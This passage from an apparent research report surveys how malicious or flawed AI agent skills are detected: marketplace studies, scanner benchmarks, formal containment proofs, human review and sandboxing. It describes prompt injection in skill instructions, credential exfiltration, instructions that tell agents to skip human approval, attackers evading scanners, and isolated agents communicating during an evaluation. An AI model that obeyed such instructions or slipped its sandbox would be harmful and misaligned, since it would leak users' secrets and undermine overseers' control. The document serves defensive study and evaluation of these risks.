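Recall barely changed, but the tool now flagged about two thirds of the harmless skills. Bhardwaj's 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate had an upper limit of 1.4%. That interval accounts for chance variation among skills from the same generator, but not for differences between generated and real skills. Bhardwaj had warned that real skills would be a harder test, because legitimate ones often run programs and use the network. Zhao and colleagues had an interest in the result because they were comparing SkillFortify with their own tool. However, SkillFortify is public and gives the same output every time, so anyone can repeat the test.

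Better benchmark design can remove part of the problem. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) contains 9,740 items. One of its tests places each group of structurally similar malicious skills entirely in either the training set or the test set, and another keeps entire sources out of the training set. A detector that learns from examples then cannot score well merely by recognizing near-copies. For a scanner with hand-written rules, the equivalent would be a set of attacks that its author had not seen.

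### Proofs in layers

Metere proposes a more detailed guarantee called capability containment: everything a session does must fall within the capabilities that the skill's manifest declares. A script's possible effects can be worked out from its code, whereas a model's choices cannot. Metere therefore treats the model as an adversary that might request anything, and combines several methods:

- Abstract interpretation covers the scripts. The capabilities include details such as which folder a script may write to or which hosts it may contact.
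- A typed gateway covers the model's tool calls. It uses a refinement type, a data type with a condition attached, so that it accepts a call only if the manifest declares the capability the call needs.
- Bounded model checking covers the record of what happened. A solver searches all possible sessions up to a fixed length, typically about 100 calls, for one that changes something without a matching approval in the audit log. For longer sessions, the software compares changes with the log while the agent runs.

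In Metere's worked example, a skill downloads and summarizes web pages. Its manifest declares network access and reading from a cache folder, but the script also writes to that folder. The analysis finds the undeclared write, and the operator must then either add it to the manifest or change the script.

This scheme could catch Ana's flaw. If the skill always extracted into `/home/ana/data` and its manifest limited writing to that folder, the analysis would reject the original script. But if the manifest allowed writing anywhere, the flawed script would pass with a valid proof.

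The layers leave much unproved. A model can reveal a secret in an ordinary message to the user, which requires no declared capability. Someone can trick or pressure a person into approving a harmful action, or a file can change between approval and use. The argument also depends on the agent's own software working correctly. Metere's formal definition of containment counts even requests that the gateway refuses, but the proof does not stop a model from making them, so it can support a claim only about actions that take place.

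The published software is weaker than the method. It analyzes scripts with regular expressions, so it shares the limits of pattern matching, although it treats constructs like `eval` as capable of anything. It enumerates possible sessions instead of using a solver, and Metere estimates that this is practical for up to ten capabilities and eight calls. Metere reports 53 passing unit tests and a demonstration, but no trial on a large collection of skills.

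### Permission and purpose

Rigorous proofs are becoming easier to produce. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes an AI agent that proved every lemma it attempted from an expert-level verification library. The proof checker Coq tested each attempt and returned any errors for the agent to fix. Producing proofs with less effort would make it practical to verify many more skills, but someone still has to decide which properties to prove.

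A proof that a skill stays within its permissions does not show that anyone should use it. The Git hook that sent a user's environment file to an outside address needed permission to read that file and to use the network. Its manifest could declare both, and a sound analyzer could prove that the hook used no other permissions, but it would still leak passwords. Metere therefore has human curators decide whether a skill should exist, and uses proofs only to check that it stays within its declared capabilities.

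Static analysis can still inform that decision by showing what a skill can do. Once a reviewer learns that a "backup" script uploads every presentation, they can ask who runs the server and whether the user agreed to send files there, neither of which can be determined from the code.

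## How often are automated skill reviews right?

Marketplaces and researchers have run automated reviews on hundreds of thousands of skills. The share of skills found to be bad ranges from 0.16% to about 42% across reviews, partly because the scanners differ and partly because the reviews use different definitions of "bad".

A vulnerable skill has a weakness that could lead to harm, whatever its author intended. A malicious skill is one its author meant to be harmful. A suspicious skill has a feature that needs a closer look, and it may turn out to be vulnerable, malicious or neither. Ana's extraction script is vulnerable but not malicious.

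### What the marketplace studies counted

In their January 2026 study, Liu and colleagues analyzed 31,132 of the 42,447 skills they had collected, after dropping duplicates, near-empty files and skills no longer online. Pattern rules and a set of ready-made text classifiers selected 12,847 candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each candidate in full and identified 8,126 skills, or 26.1% of those analyzed, as having at least one vulnerability.

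The study used "vulnerability" to cover deliberate password theft, careless code, and risky habits such as not pinning library versions. Liu and colleagues say their method cannot reliably tell these apart. They found patterns that strongly suggested malice in 5.2% of the skills but did not run the skills to check, so those skills are only suspected of being malicious.

Some of the same researchers then tried to count only malicious skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, collected 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces and narrowed them down in stages:

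1. Pattern rules, together with a language model that read the instructions, picked out 4,287 candidates.
2. The researchers ran each candidate in an isolated container that held fake passwords and keys, and recorded what it did. Of these, 762 did something that warranted a closer look.
3. Two researchers independently compared the behavior of those 762 with their code and documentation, and confirmed 157 as malicious.

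The 157 malicious skills make up 0.16% of the collection. The marketplaces removed 147 of them within 30 days of being notified, which supports the labels. A single actor was behind 54.1% of the malicious skills, so adding or removing one such campaign would change the rate considerably.

The true share of malicious skills is probably higher. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds, and the researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. They rechecked 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed. About 2% of that sample were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold, which suggests roughly 80 missed attacks among the unconfirmed candidates. Another 93% contained dormant code that had not run within the time limit. Dormant code is not necessarily harmful, but if a tenth of those skills were malicious, the overall share would be about 0.6%.

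The figures of 26.1% and 0.16% could both be roughly right, because ordinary software has many weaknesses. *SkillMutator* (2026) reports that four language-model scanners each flagged problems in every one of 17 unmodified official Anthropic skills, with averages of 6.4 to 9.6 findings per skill. Direct inspection showed that the findings were genuine openings for an attack, although nobody suspects these skills of being malicious.

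### Looking at the surrounding repository

Scanners disagree even when they examine the same skills. In March 2026, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues gathered 238,180 unique skills from three marketplaces and GitHub for *Malicious Or Not* (2026). The share of skills flagged ranged from 3.8% for one scanner on the marketplace Skills.sh to 41.9% for another on ClawHub. Five scanners had examined the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one of them flagged, 6,032 were flagged by only one scanner and 33 by all five.

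Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that many alarms were false because scanners examine a skill without the project it belongs to. For example, a script that deploys software to a server looks alarming by itself but is ordinary in a deployment tool. To test this, they sampled 2,887 pairings of a skill with its GitHub repository, using skills that both Cisco's open-source Skill Scanner and a GPT-5.3 reviewer had rated as high-risk. A language model read the skill's instructions, the repository's introduction and up to three other files, then judged whether they fitted together and whether the repository looked malicious. Only 15 of the pairings (0.52%) involved a suspicious repository that was not a security tool.

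This is good evidence that scanners flag many ordinary projects, but weaker evidence about the skills themselves, because a malicious skill can sit in an otherwise normal-looking repository. Two researchers checked 18 of the repositories by hand and found all of them benign, but with so small a sample, the true share of malicious repositories could still be as high as about 15%. No labeled collection of malicious repositories existed, so the study could not measure how many malicious skills the method would wrongly clear. The study also left out ClawHub, which hosts skills without their repositories.

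A skill that an agent wrote for itself may have no surrounding project, and the closest equivalent is the record of the task that produced it. For the Git hook that uploaded environment files, that record would show that the upload began as one user's request.

### Why the same scanner can be wrong in one library and right in another

How likely a flagged skill is to be bad depends on how common bad skills are. As an invented example, suppose a scanner catches 95% of bad skills and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. The table applies these rates to two collections of 100,000 skills. In the first, 0.16% are bad, as in the February marketplace study. In the second, 34.5% are bad, the average rate of flawed tools in Shao and colleagues' test of agent-written code.

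| | 0.16% bad | 34.5% bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad skills | 160 | 34,500 |
| Bad skills flagged | 152 | 32,775 |
| Good skills flagged | 4,992 | 3,275 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 3.0% | 90.9% |
| Share of passed skills that are bad | 0.008% | 2.7% |

A reviewer would go through about 33 false alarms for every real one in the first collection, while ten out of eleven alarms would be right in the second. Shao and colleagues chose tasks that would expose flaws, so 34.5% is not an estimate of the rate in real libraries, and nobody has published such an estimate. But alarms can be useful at much lower rates, since most of this scanner's alarms are right once more than 5% of the skills are bad.

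Cisco's scanner flagged 14% of the Skills.sh skills that Holzbauer and colleagues gave it. If 0.16% of those skills were malicious, at most about 1% of the skills it flagged could have been malicious, even if it missed none.

Marketplaces can also change quickly. *SkillLite* (Ou, Deng et al., 2026) cites a Cisco report that one campaign had planted more than 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, about 20% of its skills. At that rate, 83% of the imaginary scanner's alarms would be right.

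This means that someone reviewing an agent's own library may have more reason to trust alarms than a marketplace does, but has less reason to trust a clean result, since one in every 37 skills that passed in the second column is still flawed. The owner of a library can also usually repair the code, while a marketplace has to decide whether to remove a stranger's skill. For the owner, a false alarm takes only the time needed to check it.

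The assumption that the scanner works equally well in both places is optimistic, because most skill scanners look for malice, whereas an agent's own library is more likely to contain honest mistakes. If the scanner caught only 30% of those mistakes, about 76% of its alarms would still be right, but 28% of the skills it passed would be flawed. A team that saw mostly correct alarms could wrongly conclude that the scanner was finding most of the problems.

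### Rules and language models

Measured results are mostly worse than the invented ones. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested Cisco's scanner on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, with and without its optional language model. *MaliciousSkillBench* includes a classifier trained on the words in labeled skills and tested on skills from sources absent from its training data. *SkillVetBench* (2026) used a language model to judge 100 labeled skills. The table also includes Liu and colleagues' January method, which they checked against 200 human-labeled skills. "Bad" means vulnerable in that row and malicious in the others.

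| Reviewer | Bad skills caught | Good skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner without a language model | 91% | 33 of 60 |
| Cisco's scanner with Qwen3 8B | 85% | 40 of 60 |
| Trained text classifier, unfamiliar sources | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| January method, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52 of 63 | 8 of 137 |
| SkillVetBench's language-model judge | 78 of 78 | 0 of 22 |

The test sets differ too much for the table to rank these reviewers. But it does show that a scanner can catch nearly everything by flagging most of its input, as the text classifier did.

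A language model can cut the false alarms because it can take a skill's purpose into account. In the January study, the pattern rules alone had a precision of 71.4% and a recall of 91.2%. Adding the language model raised precision to 86.7% but lowered recall to 82.5%, because it also discarded some real problems. The model has to be good enough, since adding Qwen3 8B, a small model, lowered both the precision and the recall of Cisco's scanner.

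SkillLite helps small models review skills. Ordinary programs first extract the security-relevant behavior from the package. The model then works out from `SKILL.md` what the skill should need to do and judges whether the extracted behavior fits. Ou and colleagues tested five small models on three benchmarks, and SkillLite had a higher F1 score than simply asking the model for a verdict in all 15 combinations. Its main configuration scored 0.905 and 0.966 on two of the benchmarks, but 0.807 on the third, which contained malicious skills that the February study had found in real marketplaces.

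SkillVetBench's perfect score included no false alarms, but the test had only 22 harmless skills, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 13%. At that rate, in a marketplace where 0.16% of skills are malicious, about 99% of alarms would be wrong. The paper cautions that a test of 100 skills cannot certify perfection.

Some apparent false alarms identify real weaknesses in skills that aren't malicious. *SkillSecurer* (2026), which looks for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit through a skill's instructions, raised 87 flags on 130 skills that were probably benign. When the researchers checked the flags by hand, the evidence supported 11 of 17 even in the category with the largest share of unsupported findings. A marketplace looking for malware would count these as errors, but the owner of a library would want to know about them.

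A review's accuracy also depends on what the model is asked. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) studied instructions that loosen human oversight, such as telling an agent to proceed without approval. The best scanner configuration detected them with an F1 score of 0.36. The same model that powered the scanners' language analysis scored 0.65 when asked about such instructions directly.

### Human reviewers

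People also find more security flaws when they know to look for them. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 participants, most of them experienced developers, to review 160 lines of Java for a website's registration system. The code had two security flaws: it wrote users' passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with an outdated method. Of the 33 participants who received no instructions about security, 1 found the first flaw (3%) and 7 found the second (21%). Of the other 117, who knew that the review was about security, 46% found the first and 62% found the second. Some of them also had a checklist, but it made no significant difference, even when the researchers had tailored it to the code.

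An earlier experiment is closer to Ana's case because it tested whether reviewers notice when a program fails to check its input. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 participants about 140 lines of Java with one such flaw. For 80 of them, the flaw was SQL injection, a well-known problem in which a user's input can become part of a database command. For the other 66, the code accepted negative quantities, a less familiar problem.

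| | SQL injection | Unchecked quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 of 80 (65%) | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Found only after a warning that the code had a vulnerability | 13 | 7 |
| Never found | 15 | 45 |

A person reviewing Ana's script would probably do much better if they had come across path traversal before. The participants in both experiments were volunteers reviewing unfamiliar code, and few were likely to be security specialists. The 2022 researchers also gave their code and a checklist to two security engineers, who both found both flaws. Neither experiment measured false alarms or used deliberately disguised code, so the results do not show whether people review skills better than scanners do.

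Reviewers may also be paying less attention than they used to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked reviews in open-source AI research projects on GitHub. By June 2026, people left 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Better code would also attract fewer comments, so this is only indirect evidence.

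Time is the main obstacle to having people review skills at scale. The two security researchers who labeled skills for Liu and colleagues' January study spent 15 to 30 minutes on each. At that pace, one person would need roughly four to eight years of full-time work to label all 31,132 skills, but 25 to 50 hours for an agent's library of 100. The two researchers also initially disagreed on 34 of the 200 skills, which a third researcher had to settle.

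### Curated sources and pinned versions

Benchmarks measure scanners against a fixed set of attacks, but real attackers can adapt. *The sorry state of skill distribution* (June 2026), a post by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that people who write malicious skills have got them past a published scanner when they could test against it. The company recommends that organizations use curated collections instead of open marketplaces, pin each skill to a specific version, and control who can add or update skills.

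Pinning a skill to the reviewed version matters because a review covers only the files that the reviewer saw. Holzbauer and colleagues found that marketplace listings for 121 skills pointed to seven GitHub repositories that a stranger could have taken over. Anyone who installed the latest version after a takeover would have received whatever the new owner put there, even if the skill had passed an earlier review.

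An accidental flaw in an agent's own library does not adapt to the scanner in this way. But an agent such as Hermes can edit its skills at any time, and the last review does not cover those edits.

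## Does code review catch inherited behavior that a text review would miss?

Code review catches inherited behavior that a text review would miss when the cause lies in the code, as with the missing check in Ana's extraction script. But inherited behavior can also come from the instructions, from how the instructions and code fit together, or from a later agent using a sound skill where it doesn't apply. Some behavior that looks inherited comes from the model itself.

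| Where the cause lies | Example | Could a text review find it? | Could a code review find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The extraction script doesn't check file names | No | Yes |
| Instructions | `SKILL.md` tells the agent to delete the working folder | Yes | No |
| Both together | The instructions run an ordinary cleanup script on the wrong folder | Only alongside the code | Only alongside the instructions |
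| Later use | A script that overwrites files runs in a folder of finished work | Rarely | It can reveal the risk but not the later use |
| The model | The agent leaves the same check out of every script it writes | No | Only in scripts already saved |

### Harm in the code alone

In *SkillScreen*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to recognize malicious skills from `SKILL.md` alone. They took 200 malicious skills, moved the commands from `SKILL.md` into a separate script and made the remaining wording neutral. The share that the model caught fell from 96.6% to 67.5%. Paraphrasing the skills without moving the commands made almost no difference. At a more sensitive setting, the model caught 99.8% before the commands were moved and 87.0% afterward, but it also flagged 20% to 24% of harmless skills.

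The model may have caught many of the remaining skills for the wrong reason. In another of the researchers' tests, SkillScreen flagged all 180 skills made from a single template, although 90 were harmless and differed from the 90 malicious ones only in their commands. It seems to respond partly to a skill's general style, which can remain when the commands are moved elsewhere. A package from an honest agent, like Ana's, might not have that style either.

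*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 17,022 skills from the marketplace SkillsMP and screened their text and code separately for signs that they exposed passwords, access keys or other secrets. The text screen kept 309 candidates and the code screen kept 2,958, with 111 in both groups. The code rules may have been broader, so these counts don't show which screen was more accurate. The researchers then ran the candidates with fake credentials, reviewed the suspicious ones by hand and confirmed that 520 skills leaked secrets. Of these, 437 leaked secrets through negligence and 83 were malicious.

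The leak involved only code in 107 of the 520 skills, only instructions in 16, and both in 397, so code played a part in 97% of the leaks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that reviewing only the code or only the instructions would miss the 397 mixed cases, but code review alone could probably catch some of them. In one of their examples, a skill advertised weather forecasts while its code read the user's credential file and sent the contents to an outside address. The description gives no warning, but the code would alarm most reviewers even if they hadn't read the description.

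### Which faults a code scanner notices

Examining the code helps only if the reviewer recognizes the fault. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, mapped what one static analyzer could and could not detect. SkillsMetric scores a package on five features:

- suspicious commands and phrases
- unusual byte patterns, which encoded or encrypted data tends to produce
- data flows, such as a program reading a password, encoding it and sending it over the network
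- unusual combinations of imported libraries
- differences between what the skill declares and what its code does

SkillsMetric uses a weighted sum to give each skill a score of up to 100, and a score of at least 25 counts as a detection. The test set had 2,000 harmless skills and 266 malicious ones. The malicious skills covered 16 types of attack, and the researchers made most of these skills by inserting an attack into a real one. SkillsMetric caught 166 of the 266 (62%), but the rate varied greatly by attack type.

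| Type of attack | Caught |
|---|---|
| Sending data to an outside address | 26 of 28 (93%) |
| Code hidden inside other data | 26 of 28 (93%) |
| Prompt injection (instructions that manipulate the agent) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Running a remote script | 8 of 29 (28%) |
| Destroying files or permissions with ordinary commands | 0 of 11 (0%) |

With so few samples, the true rate for prompt injection could plausibly be from 15% to 72%, and the rate for destructive commands could be as high as 24%. The prompt injections that SkillsMetric caught contained blocks of code, which triggered its pattern rules. It missed the ones written only in prose because they contained nothing for those rules to match.

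The destructive skills contained ordinary code that used standard calls such as Python's `shutil.rmtree`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. Legitimate cleanup scripts use the same call, so flagging every deletion would produce many false alarms. The attack needed no network connection, unusual library or encoded data, so none of the five features revealed it.

SkillsMetric is therefore good at finding code that looks unusual. Code that steals data often looks unusual because it has to collect something private and send it away, and it may also try to hide this. But deleting the wrong folder takes one familiar line of code, and whether that line does harm depends on what the folder contains.

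Ana's script resembles the destructive skills more than the thefts. It uses standard libraries, opens no network connection and contains no encoded data, so SkillsMetric would probably pass it. Replacing a text review with a malware scanner could therefore leave Ana's flaw in place, even though the scanner processes every line. A taint analysis with a rule about file names from archives would flag the script.

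### Harm in the instructions alone

In one of SkillsMetric's attack types, the attacker writes in `SKILL.md` that a project is out of date and asks the agent to delete the working folder. Reviewers can find this by reading the instructions, but not by examining only the scripts. A review of script files alone would also have missed the Git-hook habit, which passed between sessions as text.

*Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) examined 11 agents and found that only two scanned skills on installation. OpenClaw's scanner ignored `SKILL.md` entirely, and Hermes's scanner checked the body of the file only against fixed word patterns. Neither scanner reliably covered skills that an agent had created itself.

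*MalSkillBench* shows how scanner performance varies with where the harm is in a skill. A model generated 3,214 of its 3,944 malicious skills, and these passed a sandbox check. Most of the others came from the ClawHub marketplace. The table shows the share that each of four scanner configurations caught. The "code" column covers harmful code blocks inside `SKILL.md` as well as separate scripts.

| Scanner | Harm in code | Harm in instructions | Harm split between them |
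|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry's scanner with a language model | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 99.1% |
| Cisco's scanner with a language model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% |
| Cisco's scanner, rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 72.0% |

All four scanners did worst on instructions. Sentry's dropped only slightly, so the weakness isn't inevitable, but it also flagged 937 of 4,000 harmless skills. The largest gaps involved instructions that bias an agent's answers. AI-Infra-Guard caught 35.8% of these, and Cisco's scanner with a language model caught 32.1%. Harmless skills also tell an agent what role to play and how to respond, so a scanner has to determine whether an instruction serves the skill's advertised task.

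### Harm split between instructions and code

Suppose Ana's package also contains a script that deletes every file in any folder the agent gives it, and the instructions tell the agent to "tidy" the supplier's folder with this script after each extraction. If that folder holds the only copies of the archives, the skill destroys them. Neither the script nor the instruction looks harmful on its own. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) explains that even skills written in good faith need a review of both halves, because the scripts define the operations and the instructions tell the agent when to perform them and on what data.

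An attack split between a skill's instructions and its code is sometimes still detectable. In *MalSkillBench*, the instructions in these attacks prepare something, such as a downloaded or configuration file, that a script then uses. Cisco's rules caught more of the split attacks than of those in code alone, because many split attacks included a recognizable download. Split attacks are harder to catch when each half looks routine, as in the PowerPoint skill whose "backup" script uploaded the user's presentations.

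SCS, Zhao and colleagues' analyzer, can trace the edited presentation from the translated instruction through the backup script to the upload, so a rule about private data leaving the computer can apply to the whole path. SkillFortify and one other fixed-rule scanner passed the skill. Three scanners that used language models missed the leak or gave different results depending on the model, and another two found it but included some irrelevant evidence.

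Zhao and colleagues compared SCS with seven other scanners on the 234 skills they had used to test SkillFortify. They ran each LLM-based scanner with five models. SCS had the highest average F1 score, 86.9%, followed by AI-Infra-Guard with 82.9%. None of the others averaged above 74.2%.

Nearly all of SCS's lead over AI-Infra-Guard came from one model, GPT-OSS-120B. With that model, SCS scored 86.2% and AI-Infra-Guard scored 67.0%. With the other four, both averaged about 87%. The clearer advantages of SCS are that its results depend less on the choice of model and that it used about a quarter as many tokens.

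The researchers did not test SCS without the link between instructions and code, because the later stages of the analysis depend on it. The comparison therefore shows that the whole system works well, but not how much the link contributes. SCS also flagged 2,473 of 66,157 skills on ClawHub, and the researchers confirmed 627 of those as malicious after running and reading them, which left about three quarters unconfirmed.

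Truong-Le and colleagues connect a skill's prose to behavior by having an agent try the skill in a sandbox. Software records the agent's commands, file changes and network activity, and notes any harmful steps that the agent refused to take. It then looks for the source of each observation in the skill's files, because an agent might write "I will not send the passwords" when the skill never asked it to send them. Finally, a language model judges whether the evidence fits the skill's stated purpose.

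They gave the same system different evidence about 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills:

| Evidence available | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill content | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Skill content and static findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Skill content and sandbox records | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| All three | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

Adding static findings without sandbox records nearly halved the number of malicious skills caught. The findings came from general-purpose rules for malware and backdoors, and a lack of serious matches may have led the model to judge skills safe. When sandbox records were also available, the same findings helped the model catch five more malicious skills without adding false alarms. The first row doesn't measure text review alone, since a skill's content can include its scripts.

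Most of the improvement came with the sandbox records, but running the skills may not explain all of it. Claude Opus 4.8 ran the sandbox tests, and its comments and refusals were part of the evidence. The final judging system used smaller Qwen models, so it may have benefited from a stronger model's opinion of the skill as well as from the recorded behavior.

The full system caught as many malicious skills as Cisco's scanner with a language model, but raised 5 false alarms compared with Cisco's 40. However, Cisco's scanner used a model with 8 billion parameters, whereas the full system used one with 122 billion for its main decisions, so we can't tell how much of the drop in false alarms came from combining evidence and how much from the larger model.

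### A sound skill in the wrong setting

The repaired extraction script never writes outside the chosen folder, but it still overwrites any file there with the same name as one in the archive. That is fine if each delivery goes into an empty folder. But if a later agent extracts a new `report.csv` into a folder where Ana has corrected last month's `report.csv` by hand, her corrections disappear. Similarly, the personal-data program worked on customer records but left patients identifiable.

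The credential study found a much more common example. Programmers often print values to the screen while testing a program, which may do no harm on their own computers. But agent software puts a skill's printed output in the model's context. One skill for Google Workspace printed the tokens that gave access to a user's account, so a later request, or a malicious instruction on a web page, could get the model to reveal them. Exposed output of this kind accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 accidental issues that Chen, Zhang and colleagues found, and affected 352 of the 437 negligent skills.

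A code review would easily find such a print statement, which a text review would rarely find, but the reviewer would have to know where an agent's output goes. The reviewer can see that the extraction script overwrites files but can't know which folder a later agent will choose. The reviewer could still add "use only with an empty folder" to `SKILL.md`. That would turn an assumption in the code into a written instruction, although the next agent might ignore it.

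### Clean files and an unsafe model

Suppose Ana deletes her library, and the next agent writes a new extraction script with the same missing check. The omission comes from a tendency of the model, not from the library, so removing old skills won't prevent it.

Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described a related problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. It concerned a compiler, a program that translates readable source code into instructions a computer can run. The attack works as follows:

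1. An attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker adds a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it inserts both changes.
3. The attacker compiles this altered source and installs the result as the system's compiler.
4. The attacker restores the original source code.

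The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean, but the installed compiler still adds the secret password to every login program it compiles and passes both changes on to every new compiler it builds. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect someone who relies on untrusted software to process it.

His argument applies directly to Ana's script, which depends on Python and its `zipfile` library, and a clean script isn't evidence that either is sound. The argument also applies by analogy to the language model, which writes skills and turns their instructions into actions. A reviewer who approves every file in the skill library has learned little about how the model will behave.

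The analogy has limits. A model can acquire an unsafe habit through training without anyone planting it. Thompson's change also left no trace in the readable source, whereas a model that habitually omits a check leaves the omission in each script it saves. A code review can catch the omission in each script, but it cannot correct the habit, and it has nothing to examine if the habit affects only how the model follows instructions.

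Chen, Ji and colleagues provide some evidence that a skill's effect depends on the model. They ran malicious skills in a sandbox containing a planted secret and checked whether the secret leaked. It leaked in 1 of 150 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 12 of 236 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two models did not receive identical sets of skills, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but 10 of Gemini's 12 leaks involved types of attack that Claude had also faced. Because these skills were malicious, the test does not show how often a model causes harm when every file is clean.

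David A. Wheeler later developed a way to detect Thompson's attack by rebuilding the first compiler with a second one and checking whether the result matches the original bit for bit. Language models can't be compared this exactly, because two sound models can write quite different scripts for the same task. A rougher test is to compare an agent with and without its library, as Mao and colleagues did. If the harm appears in both cases, the reviewer should look at the model or the software around it.

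### The missing comparison

A literature search found no direct test of code review against text review, so the case for code review has to be inferred from related experiments. A direct test would use a library that agents had built through their own work and that contained known faults. It would compare reviewers who read only the notes and instructions with reviewers who also examined the code.

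*MalSkillBench* comes closest to answering this question. It ran five malware scanners designed for ordinary software packages and six prompt-injection detectors on the same 7,944 skills. The less sensitive tools missed most attacks. The package scanner GuardDog caught 15.4%, and the prompt-injection detector Llama Guard 3 caught 12.9%. The more sensitive tools flagged nearly everything, and one flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills.

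Combining the two kinds of tool did not help. When an alarm from either tool was enough to flag a skill, some pairs caught every malicious skill but also flagged nearly every harmless one. A few pairs raised no false alarms when both tools had to agree, but they caught at most 5% of the malicious skills.

The prompt-injection detectors received the scripts as well as the text, so this was not a clean comparison of text and code review. None of these tools was designed for skills, so their failure is weak evidence of how well a competent reviewer would do with either the text or the code. The malicious skills also came from attackers and researchers, not from agents making honest mistakes.

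The credential study is more relevant to honest mistakes, since most of the leaks it found were accidental, but it covered only one kind of fault in published skills. Code review probably matters more in an agent's own library, because an agent that makes an honest mistake describes what it believes its script does, so the description gives a reviewer no warning.

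## What does running a skill in a sandbox add?

Running a skill in a sandbox can expose a fault that reviewers missed in the code, or limit the damage the fault does. In testing, a reviewer runs the skill on invented data and records what happens before admitting it to the library. In confinement, the agent runs an admitted skill in a sandbox every time, and the sandbox blocks certain actions.

Testing a skill shows only how it behaved in the runs that were tested, while a sandbox restricts every run inside it. However, the sandbox stops only actions that cross its boundary, and a skill may still do harm without crossing it.

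### What a sandbox shares with the host

Sandboxes differ mainly in what they share with the host, the computer they run on. The most important shared part is often the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests to open files or send data. If sandboxed code uses the host's kernel, a flaw in that kernel may let the code escape.

| Method | What the code shares with the host | What an escape would require |
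|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | The kernel and, usually, most files | A flaw in the kernel or in the rules |
| Container | The kernel and any folders the user makes available | A flaw in the kernel or a careless setup |
| Virtual machine | The hardware, through a program called a hypervisor | A flaw in the hypervisor or its simulated devices |
| WebAssembly | Only the functions that the host program supplies | A flaw in the program that runs the WebAssembly code |

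Operating-system restrictions are the lightest way to sandbox a skill. The skill runs as an ordinary program on the user's computer, and the kernel blocks requests that break the rules. A container gives the skill its own view of the files, running programs and network. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't directly expose the host.

WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs. According to the comparison *Agent Runtime Isolation*, such a program can reach only WASI, a standard set of functions for using files and other system services. Ana's script would need a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly.

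gVisor, a tool for strengthening containers, handles most of a program's kernel requests itself. According to Anthropic's deployment guide, an attacker would have to break gVisor first and would then have only limited access to the real kernel. The guide also cautions that virtual machines are not automatically safer than gVisor, because their security depends on the hypervisor. They needn't be slow, since Firecracker, a lightweight design, can start one in under 125 milliseconds.

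These differences matter for code that attacks the kernel, but Ana's script only writes files, so her safety depends on which folders it can write to. Even a virtual machine would not protect her startup file if she gave the machine write access to her real home folder.

### File and network limits in coding agents

Claude Code and Codex both use operating-system restrictions to sandbox commands on a user's own computer, but their defaults differ. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, according to Anthropic's documentation. Commands can then write to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. They can still read most of the computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. By default, Codex runs commands in a sandbox that limits writing to the working folder and temporary folders and blocks network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals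 & security*.

Claude Code sends a sandboxed command's network traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of allowed addresses. The list starts empty, and Claude Code normally asks the user before allowing a new address. By default, the proxy checks the destination's name but not the contents of encrypted traffic, so a skill with permission to use GitHub could upload private files there. Anthropic also warns that code may be able to disguise a forbidden destination as an allowed one.

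A proxy can also keep secrets away from a skill. Claude Code has an optional feature for this, which relies on an experimental setting. A command receives only a placeholder for an access key, and the proxy inserts the real key into requests to approved addresses. If a skill printed the key, as many of the negligent skills in the credential study did, only the placeholder would reach the model's context. The feature protects only the files and variables that the user lists.

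Both products protect some files inside the working folder. Codex makes its `.agents` and `.codex` folders read-only, and Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to the project's `.claude/skills` folder. A sandboxed script therefore can't rewrite the skills that later agents inherit from those folders. But Claude Code's own file-editing tools run outside the sandbox and follow separate permission rules, so an agent could still use them to change a skill if those rules allow it.

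Strict limits also hinder useful work. Li et al. point out that a document-processing skill may need to read and write files anywhere in a project. They propose matching the strength of isolation to the access each skill declares.

Users also need to check that the isolation works. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated with each other during a July 2026 evaluation. Claude Code users can test the sandbox by asking the agent to create a file in the home folder, which should fail if that folder is off limits. The agent has to run the test because commands that the user types usually run outside the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, although a setting makes it exit instead.

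### Ana's archive in a sandbox

Suppose Ana starts Claude Code in `/home/ana/data`, turns on the sandbox and asks the agent to extract an archive there. The skill still contains the original, flawed script. The table shows what happens to four files that a malicious archive might contain.

| Name in the archive | What the script tries to do | Sandbox's response |
|---|---|---|
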